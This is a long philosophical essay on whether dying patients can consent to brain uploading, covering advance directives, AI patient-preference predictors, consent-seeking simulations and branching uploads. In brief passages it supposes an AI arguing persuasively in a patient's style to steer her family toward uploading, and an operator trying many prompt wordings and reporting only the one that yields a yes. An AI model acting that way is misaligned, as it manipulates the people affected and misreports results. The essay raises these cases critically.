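An operator could cite the ruling to support scanning Daniel, but Dutch law has a further safeguard that uploading might lack. The patient must be suffering unbearably at the time, so a doctor may not end the life of a contented person just because she once asked for it. Asscher and van de Vathorst think the directive should morally prevail even when the patient is contented. Dutch doctors are also free to refuse, and 220 of them took out newspaper advertisements saying they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware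 of it. Daniel's form might similarly permit the scan without obliging anyone to carry it out.

### Asking other people to overrule you

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens safely, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person similarly asks in advance to be overruled. People with bipolar disorder sometimes make one because they know that during mania they will refuse treatment they would otherwise want. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. In a study published in 2021 by Tania Gergel and her colleagues, 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain endorsed the idea, and most of those who did explained that illness distorted their thinking.

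The usual defence of these contracts is that a competent person is protecting their own plans against a foreseeable loss of capacity. This defence doesn't cover a competent change of mind, which is why Dworkin would hold the deranged Witness to his refusal but release the lucid one. If Agnes becomes lucid at five o'clock and asks for the scan, a clause requiring everyone to ignore her would not bind them.

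A psychiatric patient usually recovers and can then cancel the contract if it worked badly. Agnes will be dead if the operator follows her instructions, and if it follows Daniel's, only his upload will be able to judge the result. So they need to be more careful than the patient. Before signing, Daniel should know that delirium is common near death, that he may be frightened and resist, and what the staff would do to him if he did. He should also name someone independent of the operator to decide whether he has lost capacity.

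Agnes doesn't really need a Ulysses clause, because she cannot withdraw a competent refusal by saying yes while delirious. Daniel does, because agreeing to a scan is different from agreeing to be scanned even while he struggles. The Dutch woman had no such clause. She asked for euthanasia but never asked her doctors to disregard her if she later said "not now".

### How much wishes change near death

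Long-held wishes can also change before a patient becomes confused. In a 1999 study by the psychiatrist Harvey Max Chochinov and his colleagues, 168 cancer patients in palliative care marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. Typical changes were under 10 millimetres, but on average a patient's largest swing was about 33 millimetres within twelve hours and 68 within thirty days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general wellbeing were the best predictors of these scores.

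Agnes could therefore sincerely change her mind overnight while lucid, and her yes would not by itself mean she was confused. But a few hours of breathlessness could also lead her to say yes and soon take it back. Staff should relieve her breathlessness and ask again if there is time, but they must not treat her answer as invalid merely because illness influenced it.

Later research is more mixed. In 2000 Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues reported on 988 terminally ill Americans, about one in ten of whom were seriously considering euthanasia or assisted suicide. When interviewed again some months later, about half of that group had changed their minds, and almost as many others had begun to consider it. In 2014 Catherine Auriemma and her colleagues reviewed studies of end-of-life treatment preferences. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed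 the same. Preferences against treatment were generally more stable than preferences for it, which is a modest reason to trust Agnes's old refusal more than Daniel's old request. None of these studies covered uploading, and someone who wants to live may not want to live as an upload.

Earlier wishes may themselves have been inconsistent. *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer* (Kotze and Roos, 2020) describes a woman of 72 who said that if she were very sick she would want nothing done to prolong her life, but said in the same assessment that she would want resuscitation if her heart stopped after a debilitating stroke. The researcher judged that she lacked capacity, but her own psychiatrist disagreed. Directives can also fail to cover the situation that arises. When Kaspers and colleagues asked relatives about 120 people who had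 a directive and lost capacity before death, about a third thought the directive had made no difference to care. The most common reason was that the directive did not relate to the patient's situation.

### Whether a no should count for more than a yes

Many people accept that a refusal from someone who lacks decision-making capacity can stop an intervention more readily than that person's agreement can start one. Belgium's government is preparing rules on the same principle. People could request euthanasia in advance of dementia, but doctors would not go ahead if the patient later showed signs of refusing (*Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases*, The Brussels Times, 1 October 2026).

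Hospitals don't consistently behave this way. Kotze and Roos mention a suggestion that clinicians presume capacity when a patient accepts the treatment they propose. A confused man who agrees to antibiotics will probably get them, and if he pulls out his breathing tube, the nurses will put it back. In both cases, the staff are relying mainly on his need for treatment, which remains even if he refuses, although his agreement spares them from using force.

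The asymmetry can't rest on evidence, because a delirious patient's yes and no may be equally poor evidence of what the patient wants. Suppose 5 per cent of people with Agnes's history and 90 per cent of people with Daniel's want the scan when they are dying. If delirious patients say yes at the same rates as in Ruth's example, Agnes's yes raises the probability that she is willing from 5 to 6 per cent, and Daniel's no lowers his from 90 to 88. An operator that considered only these probabilities would ignore both answers.

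A better explanation is that people have a claim against others interfering with their bodies, and only a competent decision can give that claim up. Someone who isn't competent therefore keeps the claim when they refuse, and can't give it up by agreeing. English law has a related asymmetry, since the Mental Capacity Act lets people make a binding refusal of treatment in advance but not a binding demand for it. This explanation settles Agnes's case, because she never gave up her claim. It helps less with Daniel, who gave his up while competent and would have to take it back.

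Another reason to respect an incompetent patient's refusal is that doing so is usually reversible. If doctors wrongly stop a planned euthanasia, the patient is still alive and the doctors can reconsider. But stopping Daniel's scan is as irreversible as going ahead. Since he always believed the upload would be him, by his own standards the operator would be letting him die because of a word he didn't understand.

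English judges have leaned towards preserving life when an earlier refusal is in doubt. In 2003 a court considered the case of a woman who had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness and was now too ill to speak for herself. Her father testified that she had since promised to return to Islam in order to marry. The judge allowed the transfusion and said that any real doubt about such a refusal should be resolved in favour of life. A delirious yes would not by itself put Agnes's refusal in doubt, but there would be similar doubt if she had told a friend last month, while well, that she was coming round to uploading. Even then, the judge's rule would not settle her case, because she refused on the grounds that a scan would not preserve her life.

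The asymmetry is therefore weaker for Daniel when stopping means death, but it still holds for two reasons. The operator would have to hold down a frightened man to destroy his brain, and his refusal might reflect a change of mind that he can no longer explain. Staff should at least halt the procedure while they find out whether he objects to the scan or to the needle, treat any pain and wait for a lucid interval. If he calms down without becoming lucid, they can still rely on his earlier permission. If he keeps resisting, they should stop unless he specifically agreed in advance to be scanned over his protests and someone independent confirms that he lacks capacity. Some people who wanted to be uploaded would die because of this rule, but it would be worse to let operators treat every old signature as permission to use force.

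The operator also should not evade the rule by slipping a sedative into Daniel's coffee before the technician arrives. Sedation may spare him a great deal of fear if he agreed to it while he was competent, but without that agreement it only prevents him from saying no.

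## Predicting a person's answer, or simulating the person to ask

Agnes and Daniel had made their wishes known, but suppose that Ruth never discussed uploading while she was well. Once she is delirious, someone else has to work out what she would have wanted. In medicine, this person is called a surrogate and decides on behalf of a patient who lacks capacity. The usual standard is substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen.

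*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had capacity, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one they would have made. Better prediction helps answer the factual question, but the moral claim could still be false for a decision like uploading.

### How well relatives predict

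Nobody can check a relative's guess against the wishes of an unconscious patient, so researchers use hypothetical cases. A competent patient says whether they would want doctors to revive them if, for example, their heart stopped after months in a coma, and a relative separately predicts the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of the 16 English-language studies that had used this method. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

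Surrogates were right 78 per cent of the time in the scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues thought easier, which were mostly about the patient's current health or familiar situations such as a coma. They must therefore have done worse than the overall 68 per cent in the others, and uploading would surely belong with the hard cases. Surrogates whom the patient had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

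Part of the trouble may be that people consult their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they had. A husband who wants to be uploaded could therefore sincerely report that his wife would have wanted it too.

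### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would not want it otherwise. In the easier scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time.

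Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions about their background, health, values, experience of illness and treatment preferences. Each question about treatment would specify how burdensome the treatment was, what state it would leave the patient in, how likely that state was and how long it would last. A statistical model would then estimate what, say, a 57-year-old woman with a college education and a severe head injury would want. Doctors and relatives would consult it only if they knew neither what the patient wanted nor which treatment was best for her.

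A survey about uploading could follow the same plan, but it should also ask whether respondents think an upload would be them. Their answer would probably predict their choice about uploading better than age or education does. Respondents would still be guessing how they would feel about something nobody has experienced.

Starke and colleagues published the first working predictor to use machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used facts a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added richer information about what the person cared about. They repeatedly fitted each model to four-fifths of the sample and tested it on the rest. The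 best model had an average accuracy of 70.6 per cent, and all three predicted better than the participants' own partners.

That is respectable for a question about CPR, but not enough to justify a scan. In the invented example from Ruth's case, where 20 per cent of patients want to be uploaded, a program that always predicted "no" would be right 80 per cent of the time and never identify a willing patient. If a predictor correctly classified 70 per cent of willing patients and 70 per cent of unwilling ones, only 37 per cent of the patients it marked as willing would be willing. To raise that figure to 80 per cent, it would need to classify 94 per cent of each group correctly.

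### Training a model on one person's words

A population survey treats Ruth as a typical seventy-year-old woman with her background. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor, the P4, that would use evidence about Ruth herself. Engineers would take a large language model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a huge body of text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on her own text.

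The text could include her emails, blog posts and social media, her past treatment decisions, and transcripts of conversations with her doctor. While still competent, she could also answer questionnaires about imaginary illnesses or play a game that made her trade one value against another. Her family could supply answers after she lost capacity. Engineers could train the model on the medical material more times than on her shopping history to give it more weight.

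The model would predict which treatment Ruth would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were. It could also cite evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from earlier work in which a model predicts that a man named John would refuse to be kept alive if he could not communicate. The model cites a 1990 email in which he said so after a friend's father had a stroke. A relative could look up the email and judge whether it was a considered view or a passing remark.

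The personal record may be thin or misleading. People present a flattering version of themselves online, and few have written anything about uploading. If Ruth wrote little that bears on the question, the model may give opinions that were common in its general training text as if they were hers. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that where good personal evidence exists, people can use it without the model, and where it doesn't, the prediction is likely to mislead them. This may not cover every case, since a model might find a pattern in ten thousand emails that no grieving relative has time to read. But it fits Agnes, whose children need only read what she wrote.

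Medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model might learn from this that such patients want every available intervention, when some of them wanted protection from neglect. Someone who insists on CPR because they don't trust the hospital may be very unlikely to let it scan their brain.

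### What the tests have found

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a full prototype. The nearest experiment with real people is *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in Singapore, all aged forty or over, were asked to train an AI to make CPR decisions for them. Participants picked the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. In each, they chose before seeing the AI's recommendation and its reasons. The AI was GPT-4o, a general language model, with no fine-tuning. Its instructions included the participant's preferences and latest feedback.

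After reading the AI's reasons, participants agreed with it in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those 65, the AI had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds. The AI matched their first choice in only 56 decisions, or 75 per cent. Guessing the more popular choice in each scenario would have matched 53.

So when the AI got someone's choice wrong, it changed their mind nearly half the time. Sim and colleagues suggest that its reasoning helped people reflect, which may be true. But the same effect is dangerous when consent is disputed. An AI whose goal was for Ruth to upload could produce a plausible argument in her style, and her family might accept it as what she would have thought.

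Other tests of language models as stand-ins for particular people have given mixed results. In one of the studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models predicted individual choices with less than 60 per cent accuracy. The human participants showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the models did not. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models twenty examples of a person's moral choices about kidney allocation and asked them to predict more. The examples helped little or not at all, although they contained useful information, since a small neural network fitted to the same twenty reached about 82 per cent accuracy.

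Earp and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which researchers gave language models transcripts of long interviews with real people. The models predicted those people's survey answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

The most worrying result for uploading comes from *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), in which language models imitated respondents to a survey about trust in the health care system. The models' answers varied less than those of real people and showed much less distrust on some questions. If Ruth were suspicious of hospitals and their suppliers, a model of her with the same bias would be too ready to accept an offer from either.

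### How anyone could check a prediction

If the operator acts on a predicted no, Ruth dies and can't say whether the prediction was right. If the operator acts on a predicted yes, only the upload can comment, and its view of uploading may have changed since it woke. Even a patient who recovers from an ordinary illness may answer differently than they would have before it.

Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on competent people with hypothetical cases, as the surrogate studies did. They also propose studying patients who are close to losing capacity. The predictor would use only earlier material, and researchers would compare its prediction with what the patient said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after regaining it.

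Delirium often lifts, which gives researchers a good opportunity to test such predictions. During an episode, a predictor could estimate the patient's answer about uploading and seal the estimate, and someone else could ask the patient in the next lucid interval. The test wouldn't require scanning anyone. Patients who became lucid again would differ somewhat from those who never did, but this would still be a much closer test than a survey of healthy people.

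Even a perfect method of prediction is limited by how stable a person's wishes are. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, points out that people's own preferences about future medical decisions are only 60 to 80 per cent reliable. Suppose a model perfectly reproduces what Ruth said last year, but people like her give the same answer a year later only 70 per cent of the time. The model would then be right about her present wishes roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some patients may have no settled wish, and a useful predictor would report that instead of choosing an answer.

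### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

Even if a predictor were 99 per cent accurate and predicted that Ruth would have agreed, she still wouldn't have agreed. In a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. He imagined owning a painting whose value he didn't know. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have said yes on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

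Consent changes what other people may do because the person has exercised control over the matter. However good a prediction is, the person has not exercised that control. The prediction also depends on the situation the operator imagines. Ruth might have agreed if her grandson had asked her on a good day, but refused if a salesman had asked her after lunch. There may be no single answer to what she "would have said", so an operator could choose the situation that gives the answer it wants.

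An operator could try a hundred wordings in private and report the one that produced a yes. Language models make this easier, because irrelevant features of a question, such as its politeness, can change their answers. Somebody independent should fix the wording beforehand, as with questions at the bedside, and should also fix the number of runs. The operator should disclose every result.

Rid and Wendler's proposal avoids much of Dworkin's objection because it would use a predictor only when nobody can ask the patient and her wishes are unclear. If an unconscious woman has pneumonia, her doctors must either give or withhold antibiotics, and either choice needs a justification. Without the predictor, the decision would fall to a relative, who guesses a patient's wishes correctly two times in three, or to a doctor, who may do worse, and neither would have her consent. Choosing what she would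 probably want treats her as a person with views of her own, although she has not given permission for anything.

This reply is weaker for uploading. Ruth's doctors have a duty to treat her, but nobody has a standing duty to copy her brain, at least unless uploading would save her life. Scanning her brain, unlike leaving it alone, also infringes her rights over her body. Like other good evidence of her wishes, a strong prediction could still justify a scan in an emergency, but it would not be permission.

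Some critics think that even an accurate prediction can be disrespectful if it comes from the wrong kind of evidence. A statistical model may predict Ruth's choice from her postcode, which would not have been one of her reasons. This objection applies less to a personalised model. The philosopher Jakob Mainz also objects that people have preferences about how others predict their preferences. Agnes, given her view of uploads, would hardly want her choices predicted by a language model trained on her letters. Earp and colleagues would let people decline the predictor or exclude sources such as social media, and they note that relatives don't have to explain a patient's reasons either. If the patient never considered whether to use the predictor, they would initially rely on existing law to determine whether a relative could authorise it.

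Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest using predictions to improve decisions about a patient's best interests. The prediction is then information about what would be good for Ruth, and nobody needs to claim that she has decided. This approach suits decisions about antibiotics better than decisions about uploading, because an operator that doesn't know whether Ruth would survive a scan can't easily say whether it would be good for her.

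The most promising time to use a predictor may be before the patient loses capacity. Some commentators on the P4 suggest that it could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. Ruth could then make the prediction her own decision by signing the draft. She should write down her own answer before she sees the draft, because Sim's participants readily adopted the AI's view.

### Simulating Ruth in order to ask her

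A sufficiently powerful operator might simulate Ruth instead of predicting her answer from emails. Suppose it has a scanner that leaves the brain intact. It scans Ruth while she is delirious, builds a model of her brain, and corrects the disturbance causing the delirium in the model. The model wakes clear-headed. The operator explains uploading to the model, asks it the four questions of a capacity assessment, and then asks for permission to upload Ruth.

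The operator can trust the answer only if the model thinks as Ruth would. But a model that does so is an upload, so the operator has already done what it wanted permission to do. Running an earlier simulation to get permission for this one wouldn't help, because the earlier one would need permission too. If the scan destroys the brain, the operator can ask only after taking the one step that nobody can reverse.

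If the simulated mind says yes, its endorsement comes after the operator has already made and adjusted it. The mind may also suspect that the operator will switch it off if it says no. It would then be agreeing to escape a danger the operator created, and a sound permission rule would not count that agreement. The operator could try to remove the pressure by promising to keep the mind running whatever it answers, but the mind has no way to enforce the promise.

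Suppose instead that the operator doesn't tell the model what it is, so it believes it is Ruth in a hospice bed and answers as she would have. This gives better evidence, but it requires deceiving the model about the most important fact of its situation. If the operator tells the truth, the model learns what it is like to wake up as an upload, if it is like anything, which Ruth couldn't have known. It may then give a wiser answer than she would have, but it is no longer answering from her position.

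A "no" leaves the operator worse off, because keeping the model running continues the existence that the answer rejected, and ending the model may kill someone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for wrongs that an AI might commit against minds inside its own computations. One of his examples is an AI that runs detailed simulations of human minds to learn about human psychology and then destroys them. The model might also say, "Don't upload her, but please don't switch me off," which would be consistent if it thinks a copy is a different person.

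### Cheaper models, empty models and signed forms

The operator could use a model too coarse to be an upload, since predicting one answer usually takes far less detail than copying a mind. Anyone can predict that a committed vegan will refuse a steak, and a few sentences of Agnes's writing are enough to predict her lucid answer about uploading. For people who left a clear record, a coarse model lets the operator predict their answer without simulating them.

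Prediction works less well for Ruth, who never thought about the question. To learn what she would have decided, the operator might have to simulate her deciding, which requires the detail it was trying to avoid. Even then, the model might form a preference that Ruth never had. If the operator ran ten detailed copies of her through slightly different conversations, and six said yes and four said no, it would have good evidence that she had no settled answer, but it would also have created ten minds that it had to look after.

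A model might be accurate without experiencing anything, in which case nobody would suffer or lose a future when it ended. Earp and colleagues say that language models are generally thought to lack subjective consciousness, which is one reason few people would worry about deleting a predictor trained on Ruth's emails. But an operator that offers Ruth an upload as a way to continue her conscious life has to assume that a full test emulation of the same kind is also conscious, unless it can show that the test emulation works in some importantly different way.

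Nobody knows at what point between those two extremes a model would begin to matter for its own sake. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that would clear some programs as definitely not people. It could wrongly reject many harmless programs, as long as it never cleared a person. A table of survey results would surely pass. An operator could use any model that passed without first solving the problem of consciousness. But no test is known to work on models detailed enough to be useful here, and the more closely a model reproduces Ruth's deliberation, the harder it would be to clear.

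The remaining option is to get permission in advance. Ruth could have signed a form while well saying, "If I am too confused to answer, run a lucid copy of me and ask it." This would answer her own complaint about being copied. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, discuss consent to much simpler digital duplicates, such as chatbots that imitate Holocaust survivors. They ask what a person would need to know to give informed consent, whether the person could withdraw it later, and whether next of kin could give it for the dead. They also raise the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being duplicated, just as nobody can consent to being a slave. That seems too strong for a recording that answers questions, though it is more plausible for a copy that could itself object.

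The form would also help fewer people than it seems to, because most people willing to have an emulation made and questioned could say, while well, whether they want to be uploaded. It would help only those who are undecided and want a lucid copy to decide when the time comes. If the scanner is destructive, even they would be agreeing to the scan itself.

Above all, the form gives Ruth's permission, but the model would bear the consequences of a "no". Whether her earlier agreement could bind the model depends on whether the model is Ruth, which people will dispute. Ruth is dying and may never be lucid again, so if the operator ends the model after a two-minute interview, no clear-headed Ruth is left. If she were healthy, it would be fairly plausible that ending the model only erased two minutes of memory, like a sedative that leaves a patient with no memory of a procedure, because she would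 go on living with everything else the model remembered.

An operator should therefore not start such a model, even with a signed form, unless it is prepared to keep the model running for as long as the model wants. It should also settle beforehand who will pay for this and who can check that it happens. If the operator can't promise this, it should make do with Ruth's letters, the people who knew her and any lucid interval she has left.

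## Whether an upload can consent, and whether the original's consent binds it

Suppose a scan has gone ahead and Ruth's upload is awake. The operator can now ask the upload questions instead of predicting the answers. It still needs to know whether the upload can consent, and what to do if the upload refuses something Ruth agreed to before the scan.

### The four abilities in an upload

Understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice don't obviously require a biological brain. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) assumes that an emulation would begin with an exact copy of the original's personality, memories and values, and then develop separately. If that is right, the upload of a competent person starts out competent.

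Appreciation is the ability an upload is most likely to lack. Ruth's upload has to accept that it runs on a computer, that the operator can pause or copy it, and that the body it remembers is dead. An upload that wakes in a convincing simulated bedroom might not believe any of this. If it agrees to a change because it thinks a surgeon is about to repair its heart, its consent is invalid. Like a dying patient, it doesn't have to decide whether an upload is the same person as the original.

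An upload needs equipment supplied by its operator to express a choice. Anders Sandberg, who has written about the ethics of emulation, told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. An upload with no simulated voice could understand a question and have no way to answer it. The operator should give it a way to answer, just as doctors must help patients to decide.

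An upload may also have more time to decide than a hospital patient. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that an emulation could run faster than real time given enough computing power. At a hundred times normal speed, an upload could think about a decision for a week while the operator waited less than two hours, so the operator could seldom claim that there was no time to explain.

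### Whether an upload has to be conscious

Doctors who assess capacity assume that a patient who answers them is conscious, but nobody can yet assume this of an upload. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on how the brain converts information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might need far more detail than its supporters expect. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent also allows that consciousness might depend on what a brain is made of as well as on how it is organised.

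The operator may not have to settle this before it asks for consent. If only conscious beings can be wronged, and Ruth's upload isn't conscious, the operator has no duty to it that the upload could waive, and asking for consent would only waste a few minutes. But perhaps a being that understands its situation and has aims of its own can be wronged even if it feels nothing. In that case, the operator has duties to an unconscious upload, which may understand enough to waive them. Either way, the operator does best to ask and respect the answer.

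A sceptic might reply that nothing unconscious really understands, so an unconscious upload would only produce the sentences of someone who did. This objection matters only if the upload can be wronged despite being unconscious. It would then be like a patient who permanently lacks capacity, and someone else would have to protect its interests. That view is coherent, but it undercuts much of the case for thinking that an unconscious being could matter, which is that it might understand and choose.

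Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on which abilities give an upload moral status. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt discusses "mindclones", conscious software copies of people built from their recorded memories and habits, in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She predicts that officials will dismiss the first ones as "just code", and that people will accept them as conscious only after they have been persuasive in interviews and court cases. The first uploads might therefore have to give or refuse consent before anyone was obliged to take their answer into account.

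### Fluent speech and faulty judgement

An upload could sound exactly like Ruth and still be unable to make sensible decisions. Brain damage can do this to people. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who did very well on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. He could talk sensibly about business, but he went bankrupt in a reckless venture, and choosing a restaurant could take him hours.

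Errors in an emulation might produce similar patients. When researchers mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual checks suggested that their reconstruction had missed some synapses. Linssen and Koene think omissions like these could erase or distort an upload's memories. Engineers must also choose the length of the simulation's time steps. If the steps are too long, simulated neurons can start firing in unison when real ones would not. Halving their length typically doubles the computation, so an operator has a financial reason to make them longer. Linssen and Koene warn that cheaper emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature.

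They recommend testing both the simulated network and the person. Engineers would measure properties of the network such as how often neurons fire and how closely their activity is correlated. The upload would also answer questions about its own memories and take standard psychological tests, such as remembering a sequence of letters, planning the moves in a puzzle and changing strategy when the rules change. It should match the original rather than score highly, so if Ruth was dyslexic, her upload should be too.

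The assessor therefore needs a record of how Ruth performed, and many dying patients are too ill to provide one. If she took the tests while delirious, a close match might show only that the engineers had copied her delirium. Anyone who plans to upload should take the tests while still well.

Linssen and Koene suggest testing an upload immediately after the procedure, because leaving a biological body could itself change someone's personality, desires and goals. They consider comprehensive tests necessary but not sufficient. EVR's scores, for example, would have reassured most assessors. An upload's assessment should include some realistic decisions with delayed consequences as well as the usual questions about capacity.

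How faithfully an upload copies the original does not alone determine whether it has the capacity to consent. A perfect emulation of someone with advanced dementia could consent to very little. An upload that had lost ten years of Ruth's memories might reason well enough to consent to changes to itself, but its answer would be poor evidence of what Ruth wanted.

Testing could help, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 uploads have a hidden defect that impairs their judgement. An interviewer who only chats with them notices 20 of these and passes everyone else, so about 8 per cent of those who pass are defective. A set of tests catches 80 of the defective uploads but also fails 45 of the 900 healthy ones. With the tests, only about 2 per cent of those who pass are defective. But more than a third of those who fail are healthy, so a failed test is only a reason to investigate,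 as it is with human patients.

The presumption of capacity would be hard to extend to the first uploads, because nobody would know whether most of them had capacity. An operator should therefore test an upload's capacity before relying on its first consent to anything serious. Until then, the operator should leave the upload's mind unchanged unless something urgent is wrong. The operator doesn't need to test capacity before accepting a refusal, because nothing irreversible follows from it.

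The tests could also do harm if the operator used them to choose between versions. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. An operator that ran twenty versions of Ruth and kept the best might have ended nineteen minds. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of an article by Sandberg, also asks what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. If the operator counted willingness to sign as a sign of quality, it would have selected the upload partly because it agreed to sign.

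### Whether the upload is the person who agreed

Even a competent, accurate upload may not be bound by what the original signed, because it may be a different person. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* considers a patient, C, who has an untreatable illness and moves his consciousness to an artificial brain before his body dies. C may have survived if he is a mind, but if he is a human organism, he has died, however much the artificial mind resembles him. Even if he is a mind, the procedure complicates his survival. It would first join each half of his brain to an artificial half, then link the two artificial halves. This would leave two or three minds, and they can't all be C, because one could die while the others lived.

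The essay compares this to an early embryo that splits into identical twins. One might say both that the embryo survives and that it does not. The essay suggests that it is better to ask whether what matters to C continues.

The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping links of memory, intention and character, rather than identity. If Ruth's scan produced two uploads, neither would be identical to her, but both would continue her psychologically, and each could contain everything she cared about preserving.

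Kent thinks Parfit may be right, but future discoveries could change people's minds. He compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before genetics, someone might reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who accepted the role and was treated that way by others. DNA later revealed a further fact that many people consider important. A theory of consciousness might similarly reveal a fact that connects Ruth to only one of her uploads, or to neither.

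Rothblatt thinks a mindclone and its biological original are the same person, and that the original's consent is therefore enough to create it, just as a person can authorise "one, two or twenty-two" operations on their own face. On her view, any pain the mindclone feels belongs to a person who already exists and now occupies both a brain and a computer. But a plastic surgery patient can tell the surgeon to stop when it hurts. If a mindclone were in pain and its original felt fine, the original's permission would hardly entitle an operator to continue.

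People who work on preserving the dead are divided too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving human bodies or brains for possible revival, 22 of whom replied out of 46 invited. Asked to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards expecting a genuine revival with continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 per cent) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be one, and one was unsure. Respondents who didn't want preservation for themselves answered on behalf of someone who did, so the question favoured people with some interest in revival.

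McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere. About 40 per cent considered this death and 35 per cent survival. Supporters of emulation also disagree about branches. Some think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it would be a death. Others think deleting a branch may sometimes be acceptable as long as the memories persist.

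An operator can't settle these questions by asking the original what they believe. Agnes thought an upload would be a puppet, but this wouldn't entitle anyone to treat her upload as one.

### Two branches and one contract

Suppose a research company offers to upload Helen, who is 58 and has a fatal illness. In return, her upload will take part in experiments on sleep and learning for five years, at £40,000 a year. She is lucid, thinks it over for a month and signs. The company advances her £50,000, which she gives to her daughter. The scan destroys her brain, and the company then starts two branches, who call themselves Nell and Lena. Nell is happy to begin, but Lena refuses, though she remembers signing.

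Even if each branch is Helen, and Lena therefore seems to be breaking her own agreement, the company can't experiment on her against her will. People can withdraw consent to research even when they gave it freely. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 allowed subjects to end an experiment if they felt unable to continue, and modern research ethics lets participants leave without giving a reason. English and American courts also generally won't order an employee to go on working, though they may award damages, so the company may have a claim for money.

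If Lena is a new person, she never agreed to the five years of experiments. Helen could not agree on her behalf, just as a mother could not agree for her adult daughter. Lena's memory of signing makes the commitment feel like her own, but it doesn't bind her to a promise Helen made.

Parfit's view falls between these. In *Reasons and Persons* he imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he begs her to. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it. Parfit thought commitments might weaken as the psychological links to an earlier self weakened.

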